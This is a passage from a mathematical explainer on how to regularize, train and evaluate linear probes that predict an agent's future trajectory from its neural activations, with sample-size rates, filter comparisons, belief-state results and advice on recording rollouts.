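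The total error is therefore of order λ^β + λ^(−p)/n. Raising λ increases the first term and lowers the second. They balance when λ is proportional to n^(−1/(β+p)), and both are then of order

n^(−β/(β+p)).

Li and colleagues turn this sketch into a theorem, and Meunier and colleagues state it in a simpler form for β ≥ 1. For β between 1 and 2, ridge regression with this λ has an error of at most a constant times n^(−β/(β+p)), with high probability and for large enough n. In the terms of a linear probe, the assumptions are:

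- The pairs of activations and trajectories are independent draws from one distribution.
- There is an upper limit to the length of an activation.
- The ith largest variance lies between two fixed multiples of i^(−1/p), with p strictly between 0 and 1. Meunier and colleagues point out that earlier papers had wrongly allowed p = 1. The variances would then fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, while activations of bounded length have a finite total variance.
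- The conditional mean is linear in the activation, with smoothness β.
- Very large noise is rare: its probability falls at least exponentially with its length. Any agent that stays within a bounded space meets this condition.

The noise condition can probably be relaxed. Mollenhauer, Mücke and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal*, obtain the same rates with the same choice of λ when only the third moment of the noise (the average of its cubed size) is bounded. Their proof covers scalar outputs, but they expect the approach to extend to infinite-dimensional ones. Heavy-tailed noise does increase the number of examples needed for high confidence. With only three bounded moments, the sample size at which the noise starts to behave as if it had light tails grows roughly as one over the square of the permitted failure probability.

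Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any learning method, some distribution that meets the assumptions gives an error of at least a constant times n^(−β/(β+p)). The proof reduces the problem to one with scalar outputs. If all trajectories are multiples of a single known curve, predicting the trajectory amounts to predicting one number, so the general problem is at least as hard as the scalar one. Together with the upper bound, this means that the exponent is the same for predicting trajectories as for predicting single numbers.

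The exponent also appears in older work on functional regression. In *A Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Approach to Functional Linear Regression*, Yuan and Cai (2010) predict one number from a curve and find an optimal rate of n^(−2(r+s)/(2(r+s)+1)), where r describes the smoothness that the penalty imposes and s the smoothness of the input curves. With 1/p = 2(r + s), this is n^(−1/(1+p)), the rate for β = 1.

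To cut the excess error by a factor of ten, one needs 10^(1+p/β) times as much data:

| Smoothness | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 | p = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 18 times | 32 times | 56 times |
| β = 2 | 13 times | 18 times | 24 times |

Ridge regression gains nothing from further smoothness above β = 2, a limit the next section discusses. More data reduces only the excess error, not the noise.

These rates are for the average error over all activations, but an overseer may need to know the probe's error on a particular activation. *Robust Error Bounds for Vector-Valued Kernel Ridge Regression* (Wang and Jones, 2026) gives such a bound for outputs in any Hilbert space, and mentions trajectories as an example. The bound holds with certainty at each input, but it requires a known type of map and a limit on the length of the noise.

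### What the 2007 theory left open

Caponnetto and De Vito obtained the formula n^(−β/(β+p)) before these proofs, in 2007, according to Li and colleagues. Their result allowed infinite-dimensional outputs, but under a condition that excludes the ordinary trajectory probe. They proved the matching lower bound only for finitely many outputs, and covered only maps with β ≥ 1.

The operator-valued kernel describes how information about the output at one activation carries over to another. The condition is that this operator has a finite trace. In ordinary ridge regression, the operator is a number, such as hᵀh′, times the identity on the space of trajectories. The trace of the identity is the number of output dimensions, so it is infinite when the outputs are functions.

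The effective dimension is larger if we count directions in the space of maps B instead of the space of activations. Each direction in the space of maps pairs one activation axis with one output function, so each variance μᵢ occurs once for every output. With m outputs, the effective dimension becomes m d(λ). If the noise variance in any single output is at most s², the bound is s² m d(λ)/n, which is infinite when the output is a function, because m is then infinite. The calculation earlier in this section avoids this problem by summing the noise over all outputs first. This replaces s²m with V, which can be finite even when m is infinite.

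Closing the gap in the theory took several steps. Park and Muandet showed by counterexample that an operator central to the scalar proofs is no longer compact when the kernel is a multiple of the identity. Roughly, a compact operator is one that finite tables can approximate well. They proved without compactness that ridge regression still converges to the conditional mean, but did not look for the best rate. In *Learning linear operators*, Mollenhauer and colleagues then showed that the operator that turns B into BC has the same spectrum as C. Adding outputs repeats the variances but creates no new, smaller ones, so regularization works as it does for a single output. They call an infinite-dimensional output "just as hard" to predict as a finite-dimensional one. Li and colleagues proved the optimal upper rate and the lower bound for infinite-dimensional outputs, and extended the theory to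 some maps with β below 1.

*Infinite-Dimensional Spherical Kernel ridge Regression* (2026) shows that the rates are also independent of output dimension when the outputs all have length one, and so do not form a linear space. Future activations would be outputs of this kind if they were rescaled to a common length. When the variances fall as a power of i, the spherical rates match the linear rates without extra smoothness, up to a logarithmic factor.

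### With a fixed number of activation entries

An activation has only d entries, so its effective dimension cannot exceed d. As n grows with d fixed, λ eventually falls below the smallest variance. The error then falls as d/n, so ten times the data gives a tenth of the error.

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, analyses this case for scalar outputs. When the true map is linear and nothing limits its size, ordinary least squares has the smallest possible worst-case error. For any distribution of inputs, that error is at least

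(noise variance) × d/(n − d + 1).

When we sum over the outputs, V replaces the noise variance. An unpenalised probe does badly when n is only slightly above d. Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment had 3,000 training trajectories and activations of 2,880 numbers. If the noise has the same variance at every activation, an unpenalised linear probe on one activation would have an excess error of at least 2,880/121, or about 24, times the total noise variance. If the variances fell as in the worked case, a ridge probe with λ = 10⁻³ would have a variance of at most about 0.025 times V, but it would also have some bias.

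Reaching the d/n regime can take a very large number of examples. In the worked case, the smallest variance is 1/4,096², or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If β = 1 and λ is exactly n^(−2/3), λ falls to that value only at n = 4,096³, about 69 billion examples. For realistic sample sizes, the slower rate is therefore the better guide, even though the d/n rate eventually replaces it. Strictly speaking, Li and colleagues' lower bound does not apply to a linear probe on a fixed number of entries, because it assumes that the variances keep falling forever. It can apply to probes that use a Gaussian kernel on the activations, because these probes have infinitely many features.

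### When the outputs do cost examples

Since the variance is proportional to the total noise variance V, increasing V raises the number of examples needed by the same factor. Park and Muandet's minimal requirement for regression is that the output have a finite expected squared length. A trajectory can meet this requirement on every finite grid, yet its expected squared length can grow without bound as the grid becomes finer.

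The unweighted sums over grid points in the first section don't increase the number of examples needed, because a finer grid inflates the noise and the predictable part equally. Computing velocities from successive frames can increase it. Suppose a camera locates the agent at the fork with an independent error of one centimetre (standard deviation) in each frame. The error in each velocity then has a variance of 2 × 0.01² divided by the squared time between frames. Over ten seconds, this adds 0.2 to the total noise variance at ten frames per second, 20 at a hundred and 2,000 at a thousand, while the uncertainty about the turn itself adds at most 0.5. A higher frame rate therefore makes the probe need more examples, unless the positions are smoothed first.

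Rescaling has a similar effect. If a researcher splits trajectories into m uncorrelated components and divides each by its standard deviation, components that are mostly noise count as much as the turn does, and V can grow in proportion to m. The kernel mean embedding from the last section avoids this problem when its kernel is Gaussian, because every feature ψ(z) then has length one. The total noise variance is 1 − ‖μ(h)‖², where μ(h) is the embedding, so it never exceeds 1. With even odds at the fork and a kernel of width 1, this variance is 0.50, even though the features have infinitely many dimensions.

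The outputs can also increase the number of examples needed through the bias, even if the noise is small. An infinite-dimensional output is "just as hard" to predict as a number only if the two maps are equally smooth. Suppose the target is the activation one step later, and the network copies its activation forward, so B is the identity. Any single entry of the later activation is easy to predict, because its coefficients have a total squared size of 1. For all 4,096 entries together, ‖B‖² is 4,096. If the variances fall as i⁻² over an unlimited number of axes, the sum that defines smoothness is finite only for β below 1/2. Li and colleagues prove the same rate for such rough maps under an extra condition, which limits how extreme activations can be along low-variance axes. With p = 1/2, the exponent is then just under 1/2, and cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 100 times the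 data instead of 32.

In infinite dimensions, a bound on the operator norm of B is not enough to make learning possible. The operator norm is the largest factor by which B can stretch any input, and for the copying map it is 1, however many entries there are. In *Online Infinite-Dimensional Regression*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) consider all linear maps between two infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces whose operator norm is at most c, with inputs of length at most 1 and outputs of length at most c. They prove that for every learning rule and every sample size n, there is a distribution on which the expected error exceeds that of the best map in the class by at least c²/12.

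The idea is clearest in the version where data arrive one example at a time. Each new input is at right angles to all earlier ones. Its target has length c and lies along a new output direction, with the sign decided by a coin flip. Past examples don't help predict the next flip, so the learner's expected squared error is at least c² every time. Yet one linear map with operator norm c fits every example perfectly, because it can map each input direction to its own output direction independently of the others.

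This requires both spaces to be infinite-dimensional, so it doesn't apply to a linear probe on finitely many activation entries, though such a probe can still need many examples. When examples arrive one at a time, Raman and colleagues bound the average excess error after T examples by 6c²d/√T, where d is the smaller of the input and output dimensions. With one output, this is 6c²/√T. With 4,096 activation entries and at least as many outputs, the bound takes about 600 million examples to fall below c², which is achievable by always predicting zero. So if only B's operator norm is known, the bound grows with the number of outputs until that number reaches the number of activation entries.

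A limit on ‖B‖ removes this dependence. The map in the coin-flip example has ‖B‖² = c²T, which grows with every new direction. If ‖B‖ is at most c, the average excess error is at most 6c²/√T, even when both spaces are infinite-dimensional. This bound doesn't require the examples to be independent or the true map to be linear. Ridge regression penalises the same norm. Weaker limits also suffice in principle. The Schatten p-norm of a map is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of its stretching factors along different directions (this p is unrelated to spectral decay). It equals ‖B‖ at p = 2 and approaches the operator norm as p grows. *Learning Schatten–von Neumann Operators* (Tabaghi, de Hoop and Dokmanić, 2019) proves that maps with a bounded Schatten norm are learnable for every finite p. But at p = 10, Raman and colleagues' lower bound falls only as n^(−1/9), so reducing it tenfold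 takes a billion times as many examples.

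## How should the probe be regularized?

Regularization can limit how much a probe relies on directions in which activations hardly vary. It can also restrict the trajectories that the probe can predict, for example to smooth ones.

### Filters on the activations

Least squares divides by the variance μ along each activation axis. A spectral filter replaces 1/μ with a function g(μ) that stays bounded as μ approaches zero. The fitted map is then

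B̂ = Ĉ_yh g(Ĉ),

where g(Ĉ) has the same axes as Ĉ but g(μ) in place of each variance μ. Meunier and colleagues treat several standard methods in this way:

- Ridge regression uses g(μ) = 1/(μ + λ).
- Principal component regression uses g(μ) = 1/μ if μ is at least λ, and 0 otherwise. It fits the high-variance axes by least squares and discards the rest.
- Gradient descent starts from B = 0 and repeatedly takes a step of size τ towards a lower training error. After N steps, g(μ) = (1 − (1 − τμ)^N)/μ. Stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty of λ = 1/N, so a linear probe can be regularized even if its training objective contains no penalty.

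A filter keeps a share μg(μ) of the least-squares solution. The table gives this share for three axes of the worked example in the last section, where the variances fall as i⁻², with λ = 0.01, N = 100 and τ = 1.

| Axis | Variance | Ridge | Principal components | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 50th | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

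On the 50th axis, ridge regression and gradient descent predict turns that are far too small but still in the right direction, so a researcher could notice the correlation. Principal component regression removes that signal completely. On the 2nd axis, ridge regression loses 4% of the solution, while gradient descent loses less than one part in a trillion.

### Saturation

Ridge regression slightly shrinks the coefficients even on high-variance axes, which limits how fast its bias can fall. Along an axis with variance μ much larger than λ, it shrinks the coefficient function b by a fraction of about λ/μ, which adds about λ²‖b‖²/μ to the squared bias. The squared bias therefore falls no faster than λ² as λ shrinks, even if the whole signal is on the first axis. Principal component regression drops only the axes with μ below λ. These add at most λ^β Σ‖bᵢ‖²μᵢ^(1−β) to the squared bias, so the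 rate keeps improving as the smoothness β increases.

Meunier and colleagues prove that ridge regression has this limit, called saturation. If β is at least 2, no choice of λ makes its error fall faster than n^(−2/(2+p)), where p is the spectral decay. Principal component regression and gradient descent reach the optimal rate, n^(−β/(β+p)), even when β is above 2. With β = 4 and p = 1/2, the rates are n^(−0.80) for ridge regression and n^(−0.89) for the other two. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes about 18 times as much data with ridge regression and 13 times as much with the others.

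The lower bound for ridge regression requires noise that never vanishes and, like the lower bound in the last section, does not strictly apply to linear probes on a fixed number of entries. A smoothness of 4 is also demanding. In the worked case, it requires ‖bᵢ‖² to fall faster than roughly i⁻⁷, so almost everything predictable about the trajectory would depend on the first few axes. Principal component regression is worth trying if that holds, but its hard cut-off is riskier than ridge regression's saturation if the signal could be in a low-variance direction.

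### What trajectory-side regularization can gain

Regularizing the trajectories cannot improve the exponent of the rate. The last section's lower bound holds even when all trajectories are multiples of one known curve, which leaves nothing to learn about the shape of the output. Regularization can still reduce the noise that gets into the fit, and hence the constant in front of the rate.

How much noise a restriction removes depends on the kind of noise. At the fork, the main uncertainty is whether the agent will turn left or right. The noise from this uncertainty is a multiple of the right-turn path r(t), and so is the signal, so any restriction that preserves the signal also preserves this noise. Sensor errors are spread over many shapes that no agent's path resembles, so a restriction can remove much of them.

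### Truncated bases

A truncated basis restricts predictions to combinations of a few fixed functions, so the probe predicts a few coefficients instead of a whole curve. For these functions, Wu and colleagues use either B-splines, which are made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, or the principal components of the recorded trajectories. They choose the number of B-splines by cross-validation and keep enough principal components to explain a set share of the variance.

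Suppose a poor sensor locates the agent at the fork ten times a second, with independent errors whose standard deviation is half a metre. Over ten seconds, these errors add 2.5 to the total noise variance. Projecting the paths onto cubic polynomials, which have four free coefficients, leaves 4/100 of that, or 0.1. However, no cubic matches the turn exactly, and the best one differs from r(t) by 0.11 in squared length.

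Which effect is larger depends on the sample size. If h₁ lies on the 2nd axis of the worked case, with variance 1/4, and λ = 10⁻⁴, the misfit adds 0.027 to the average squared error at any sample size. The cubics reduce the variance by about 2.4 × 78/n, where 78 is the sum of the squared shrinkage factors from the last section. This reduction is 0.19 with 1,000 examples but only 0.002 with 100,000, where the cubics do more harm than good. The two effects are equal at about 7,000 examples, so the size of the basis should grow with the amount of data.

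### Roughness penalties

A roughness penalty allows any shape but charges for sharp bends. Wu and colleagues add

ρ ∫ (ŷ″(t))² dt

to the squared error of each predicted path ŷ, where ŷ″ is its second derivative and ρ the strength of the penalty. Their alternative for B-splines penalizes the squared second differences c_j − 2c_{j−1} + c_{j−2} of neighbouring coefficients.

When a path is built from cosine waves, the first penalty shrinks high-frequency waves the most. The second derivative of a wave of frequency ω is ω² times as large as the wave itself, so a linear probe with no other penalty keeps a fraction 1/(1 + ρω⁴) of the wave. With ρ = 1, it keeps 99% of a wave with a 20-second period, but only 1% of a wave with a two-second period.

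Besides the ridge penalty, one can penalize the roughness of the coefficient functions. Each wave then has its own ridge penalty, λ + ρω⁴. *Vector valued reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces and universality* (2008) gives the general form of this result. A kernel that treats output directions differently splits the problem into separate scalar ridge regressions, with penalty λ/σᵢ for a direction with kernel weight σᵢ. A roughness penalty therefore sets a separate λ for each output direction.

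Penalties of this kind have good theoretical support in functional regression, but much of it is for problems where the input is a curve. Crambes, Kneip and Sarda (2009), in *Smoothing splines estimators for functional linear regression*, predict one number from a curve, penalize the roughness of the coefficient function along that curve, and prove that the resulting convergence rate is optimal. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Penalized Function-on-Function Regression Under a Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Framework*, prove an optimal rate for predicting curves from curves. The entries of an activation, unlike the points on a curve, have no meaningful order. Entry 17 is no closer in meaning to entry 18 than to entry 900, so for a probe it makes sense to penalize roughness only along the trajectory.

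There, a roughness penalty lowers the error if the average path is smooth and the noise is jagged. It adds bias if the average path has abrupt changes, such as a gripper closing. At the fork, the penalty makes the predicted turn begin before second 4, which would mislead anyone who wants to know when the agent will act.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression learns the basis from the data. It limits the map B to rank q, so every predicted path is a combination of q shapes. Turri, Kostic and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized algorithm to solve reduced rank operator regression*, give the exact solution when there is a ridge penalty as well. In the notation used here, with both the activations and the trajectories centred, the steps are:

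1. Compute the covariance Ĉ and the cross-covariance Ĉ_yh from the training data.
2. Form M = Ĉ_yh(Ĉ + λI)^(−1/2).
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of M, which writes M as a sum of rank-one maps with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and keep the first q terms. Call the result M_q.
4. Set B̂_q = M_q(Ĉ + λI)^(−1/2).

This works because the penalized training error equals a constant plus ‖B(Ĉ + λI)^(1/2) − M‖², and truncating the decomposition gives the closest map of rank q to M. The jth shape lowers this error by σⱼ². Multiplying out the last step gives the ordinary ridge prediction, projected onto the first q output shapes. For large problems, Turri and colleagues replace the full decomposition with a faster one that works in a small random subspace.

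The shapes differ from the principal components of the trajectories. If gusts push an agent from side to side, the sway may be the largest component of the recorded paths even though no activation predicts it. Reduced-rank regression orders shapes by how well the activations predict them, so it would tend to leave the sway out.

Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, choose the rank by fitting the full map without a ridge penalty and counting the singular values of the table of fitted outputs that exceed a threshold. For independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every output, the threshold is slightly more than s(√m + √d), where m is the number of outputs and d the number of linearly independent activation entries. Up to a constant factor, the error summed over the training examples is at most the signal in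 the dropped shapes plus s²q(m + d), where q is the rank. Least squares has an error of s²md. With m = 40 and d = 2,880, the noise terms are 8,760s² at rank 3 and 115,200s² for least squares.

Trajectory noise is rarely so evenly spread. In *Vector-Valued Least-Squares Regression under Output Regularity Assumptions*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and colleagues (2022) study a similar method, which projects ridge predictions onto their own main directions, for outputs in any separable Hilbert space. The leading term of their bound depends on the total noise variance for ridge regression, but only on the noise in the q noisiest output directions for the reduced-rank probe. The method therefore helps most when the signal is concentrated in a few shapes and the noise is spread over many. Their result also requires the map to be well aligned with the main shapes, because otherwise the data will not be enough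 to find those shapes.

At the fork, a rank-one probe meets these conditions for the sensor errors. Once it has found the shape r(t), it removes 99% of the sensor noise without the bias of the cubics. But it keeps all the noise from the agent's choice. *Adaptive Estimation in Multivariate Response Regression with Hidden Variables* (2020) examines this second kind of noise, in which an unobserved variable moves many outputs together. Reduced-rank regression is then no longer optimal, and a ridge penalty is preferable, according to the paper.

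Setting the rank too low adds a bias that more data cannot remove. A low rank limit drops the shapes with the smallest singular values first, and these may include a rare detour or a movement of a few centimetres. Someone probing for such behaviour should check that the limit has not excluded it.

### Belief states

For some processes, theory supplies the rank. A hidden Markov process moves at random between a finite number of hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. The vector of these probabilities is the belief state, η. If T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, then the probability that the next tokens are x₁, x₂, …, x_k is

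η T⁽ˣ¹⁾ T⁽ˣ²⁾ ⋯ T⁽ˣᵏ⁾ 1,

where 1 is a column of ones. This is linear in η for every possible future. The expected value of any feature of the future is therefore a weighted average of its expected values from each hidden state, with the beliefs as weights.

Suppose the process has S hidden states and η is a linear function of the activation, plus a constant. Then the conditional mean of any trajectory is too, with rank at most S − 1 because the beliefs add up to one. The same holds for the kernel mean embedding, even though it has infinitely many dimensions. Limiting a probe with a constant term to rank S − 1 therefore adds no bias. The fork, the simplest case, has two hidden states, "will turn right" and "will turn left", so the probe needs only one shape.

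Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks store beliefs linearly in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on such processes and fitted linear maps from activations to the exact beliefs. For a process with three hidden states, the beliefs lay in a plane within the 64-dimensional activations. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states predict the same next token but different later ones. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore held information about later tokens that is missing from the next-token probabilities.

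That result required combining the activations of all layers, since no single layer represented the beliefs linearly. Linearity also isn't inevitable, since Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task without a linear belief representation. But *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that trained recurrent networks and transformers both represent beliefs linearly.

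Work in 2026 moved to larger models and more natural data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes chosen to be predictable. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, though the smallest model did worse on some tests. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a ridge probe recovered a noisy version of an eight-state belief from a model trained on text with a planted hidden variable.

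The number of hidden states can grow very quickly when a process has several independent parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combines five processes with three-dimensional states. A joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about the five parts need only ten, and the trained transformers used about ten. A linear trajectory probe can predict each part's future from these ten numbers, but it cannot represent the probability that two parts both do something, which is a product of two probabilities. To predict such joint events, the probe needs products of activation features as inputs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) gives an upper limit on the dimension for agents that influence each other, also with tests on small transformers.

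None of this establishes that a low rank is right for a general-purpose model. Shai and colleagues (2024) expect the full beliefs for natural language or board games to have more dimensions than the activations, so a network would have to compress them. When the data-generating process is unknown, the rank has to be chosen by held-out error.

### One penalty or one for each look-ahead

Distant events are usually harder to predict, so they tend to need a stronger penalty. For a single activation axis with coefficient b and noise variance v, the λ that minimizes the expected error is v/(nb²). If the coefficient at look-ahead 10 is a tenth of that at look-ahead 1 and the noise is the same, the best λ is 100 times as large. One λ for both would leave the distant prediction too noisy or shrink the near one too much.

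But separate penalties can distort the predicted path. At the fork, each agent keeps the same sideways position after second 6. If h₁ has variance 1/4 and λ is 0.01 at second 7 but 0.25 at second 8, the probe predicts positions of 0.96h₁ and then 0.50h₁, so the predicted path slides about halfway back to the centre.

Tuning λ separately for each look-ahead is better for finding out how far ahead an activation carries information, because with a single λ a fall in accuracy may come from a badly chosen penalty. A single λ is safer for displaying or monitoring a whole path. A compromise is to let λ rise smoothly with look-ahead, which requires tuning only two numbers, the starting value and the rate of increase.

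### Holding out whole tasks

λ, ρ and q can be chosen by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. How good the choice is depends on how the data are split. Suppose a dataset has 50 rollouts in each of 100 mazes, and the activations identify the maze. With a random split, almost every test rollout has about 40 training rollouts from the same maze. A probe can then do well by memorizing the average path through each maze, and a weak penalty makes this easier. Cross-validation will therefore tend to select a penalty that is too weak for a new maze.

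Holding out whole mazes, or whole tasks in general, removes this advantage. The average trajectory, the principal components and the basis must also come from the training tasks alone. A fair estimate of the final error needs two levels of splitting, an inner one to choose the settings and an outer one with tasks that played no part in the choice.

Holding out positions instead of whole sequences doesn't always change the result. Balcells and colleagues trained their probes on a random 20% of the positions in each sequence, and R² was similar when they tested on held-out sequences instead, except for some versions of one family of processes. Wu and colleagues choose ρ by cross-validation, holding out time points instead of subjects. This is reasonable for smoothing a curve, but for a probe it mostly tests whether the missing points can be filled in from their neighbours on the same path.

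### When a smooth plan is only an endpoint

Trajectory-side regularization can also make a forecast look more like a plan than the activation justifies. Suppose that agents end one metre to the right or left, equally often. Half of them move to that side between seconds 1 and 3, and the other half between seconds 7 and 9. The activation determines the side but holds no information about the timing.

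For an agent that ends on the right, the conditional mean rises to half a metre by second 3, stays there until second 7 and then rises to one metre. This odd shape is at least a hint that the probe has averaged two routes. A very strong roughness penalty replaces it with a nearly straight line, from 0.03 metres at the start to 0.97 at the end. No agent walks that way, though the line looks like a steady, deliberate crossing. The penalty has this effect because a spline has the least roughness of all curves through given points, a fact that Crambes and colleagues use. For two points and a penalty on the second derivative, that spline is a straight line.

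The overall error does little to show whether a probe has captured the route. The unsmoothed probe explains 71% of the variance in the paths and the smoothed one explains 69%, although neither contains any information about the route beyond its endpoint.

A first control is to fit a second probe with the same regularization but only the endpoint as input. If there are several possible destinations, the input should be the probability of each one, as predicted from the activation. In the example, this probe also reaches 71% without smoothing and 69% with it, so the activation adds nothing. Balcells and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether next-token probabilities alone could explain their belief probes.

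A stricter control compares only rollouts with the same starting point and endpoint. It subtracts each group's average path and tests, on held-out tasks and without output smoothing, whether the activations predict the deviations from that average. In the example, the held-out R² would be zero or slightly below. If the activation also encoded the timing linearly, R² could reach 1. When each group is small, an alternative is to shuffle the activations among rollouts that share a starting point and endpoint, then refit the probe. If the held-out error doesn't rise, the original probe had no usable information about the route. Shuffling across all rollouts would miss this problem because it also destroys the information about the endpoint.

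## How should the training trajectories be recorded?

Once each recording has enough points to show the shape of the path, adding new starting points usually improves a trajectory probe more than sampling more densely or repeating rollouts. The number of points needed depends on how smooth the paths are.

### Points per trajectory

The clearest result concerns a simpler task than regression: estimating the average of n random curves from noisy measurements at m times on each. A probe that ignored the activation and always output the same path would face this task. Let s be the number of derivatives that the curves have, in the sense that the sth derivative has a finite expected squared length. Cai and Yuan (2011), in *Optimal estimation of the mean function based on discretely sampled functional data*, prove that the smallest possible worst-case squared error is, up to a constant factor,

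- m^(−2s) + 1/n if all curves share the same measurement times
- (nm)^(−2s/(2s+1)) + 1/n if the times are random and differ from curve to curve.

The 1/n is the error that would remain even with complete recordings. In both cases it dominates once m exceeds roughly n^(1/(2s)), and further points no longer improve the rate. For 10,000 curves with two derivatives, this threshold is about ten points per curve. Without the constants, the formulas give:

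| Points per curve | Shared times | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.00073 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.00027 |
| 10 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| 50 | 0.00010 | 0.00013 |

With shared times, every curve has the same gaps, and adding more curves doesn't fill them. Random times fall in different places on different curves, so even one point per curve is enough to recover the average. This requires smoothing all the points together, because smoothing each curve separately fails when a curve has only a few points. If the number of random points varies between curves, m is the harmonic mean of those numbers, which short recordings pull down. For example, m is only 3.8 when half the curves have 2 points and half have 50.

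At the fork, the agent's sideways velocity jumps at seconds 4 and 6, so s is 1 and the threshold for 10,000 rollouts rises to 100 points, or ten per second. That threshold is for the worst-case curves with one derivative. The right-turn path is straight except at two corners, so joining points recorded once a second with straight lines would give a squared error of at most about 0.01, compared with a squared length of 4.67 for the path itself. A signal that jumps, such as a gripper's open or closed state, lacks even one derivative, so the theorem does not apply. A sequence of moves or tokens has nothing between its steps, so one can record every step.

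A probe has to estimate many coefficient functions instead of one average. *On Function-on-Scalar Quantile Regression* (Liu, Li and Morris, 2020) predicts quantiles of a curve, such as its median at each moment, from a fixed number of inputs. For a shared grid, it obtains the same rate and threshold as Cai and Yuan. Its basic method fits each grid point separately and joins the estimates, much like a set of separate probes. In simulations for the median, with 400 curves of 128 points each, smoothing the coefficient functions over time cut the squared error by about half for one function and two thirds for another. Smoothing can therefore reduce error even where it leaves the rate unchanged.

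The threshold may be lower when the input has thousands of activation entries. *Functional linear regression from sparse to dense designs* (Yan and Yao, 2026) studies infinite-dimensional inputs and random measurement times. Recording the outputs at only m times adds a term of order (nm)^(−2s/(2s+1)), as it does for the mean, but s now describes the smoothness of the coefficient functions over time. The error with complete recordings is n^(−1/(1+p)), where p is the spectral decay. This is larger than 1/n, so fewer time points are needed before the added term becomes negligible. With p = 1/4, s = 1 and 100,000 trajectories, the threshold is about 10 points, compared with 316 for a mean function. With p = 1/2, as in the worked case of earlier sections, there is no threshold, and a few points per trajectory achieve the full rate up to a logarithmic factor. Yan and Yao's inputs are curves, so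 applying these figures to activations is an extrapolation.

All these thresholds are for the error averaged over time, but an overseer may care more about the largest error at any one time. For mean functions estimated from trajectories sampled at shared times, Berger, Hermann and Holzmann (2023), in *From dense to sparse design*, find that the largest error has a range between sparse and dense sampling in which measurement noise dominates. They also show that interpolation, which is good enough for the average error, is suboptimal for the largest error when sampling is dense.

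If measurements are easy to collect, the simplest choice is to record every episode at the same closely spaced times. If each measurement takes a lot of work, for example because a person has to label it, it is better to vary the times between episodes and fit coefficient functions that are smooth in time. Separate probes for each moment would then have too few examples.

### New starting points or repeated rollouts

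When a researcher collects J rollouts from each of n starting points, the rollouts from the same point share one activation. Fitting ridge regression to all the rollouts therefore gives the same map as fitting it to one example per starting point, the average of that point's J paths.

The noise in that average has two parts. The part between starting points, V_b, comes from whatever the starting point determines but the probe does not predict from the activation. It is the same in every rollout. The part within starting points, V_w, comes from chance events during the rollout, and averaging divides it by J. Since V = V_b + V_w is the total noise variance for a single rollout, the variance bound from the section on sample size becomes

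variance ≤ (V_b + V_w/J) d(λ)/n,

where d(λ) is the effective dimension. With a fixed budget of M = nJ rollouts, this equals (J V_b + V_w) d(λ)/M, which never falls as J rises. If the two parts are equal, ten rollouts from each of 1,000 starting points give 5.5 times the variance of one rollout from each of 10,000.

Agents at the fork with h₁ = 0 illustrate both extremes. If each agent chooses its turn at random at second 4, a second rollout from the same starting point is as informative about the average path as a rollout from another starting point with the same activation. If the turn depends instead on a locked door that the activation does not encode, every rollout from that starting point turns the same way, so a second one adds no information about the average path.

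Repetition makes sense when starting points are scarce or expensive. If setting one up costs as much as c rollouts, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

J = √(c V_w/V_b).

With c = 9 and V_w = 4V_b, this gives six rollouts per starting point. A few repeated rollouts also let us estimate V_w without a probe, as half the average squared distance between two rollouts from the same starting point. Subtracting V_w from the probe's squared error on single held-out rollouts shows how much error a better probe, or one with access to more of the network, could still remove.

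He and Jiralerspong ran an experiment that can test the formula. Their starting points are prompts, and their target is an answer's average activation. They trained on 100,000 prompts with different numbers of rollouts per prompt and scored each probe against the average of 16 rollouts on test prompts:

| Rollouts per prompt | Ridge R² | Neural probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7893 | 0.8469 |
| 4 | 0.7924 | 0.8595 |
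| 8 | 0.7940 | 0.8665 |
| 12 | 0.7944 | 0.8688 |
| 16 | 0.7946 | 0.8697 |

According to the formula, R² should fall short of a ceiling by an amount proportional to 1/J. The curves 0.795 − 0.012/J for ridge and 0.873 − 0.052/J for the neural probe match all ten scores to within 0.0005. This is only a modest test, since each curve has two fitted parameters for five scores and the formula was derived for ridge regression. Using eight times as many rollouts raised R² by only 0.005 for ridge and 0.023 for the neural probe. If the curves hold, unlimited rollouts would add less than 0.001 more for ridge and about 0.003 more for the neural probe. The neural probe probably gains more because it is flexible enough to fit more of the noise. He and Jiralerspong conclude that adding prompts helps more than adding rollouts.

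### Overlapping windows

A researcher can turn one long episode into many training examples by starting a new window at every step. But an unexpected turn affects every window that contains it, so the noise in neighbouring windows is correlated. This violates the variance bound's assumption of uncorrelated noise.

Noise enters the fit through the products εᵢhᵢᵀ of noise and activation. If ρⱼ is the correlation between these products for windows that start j steps apart, n windows are worth about

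n_eff = n/(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …))

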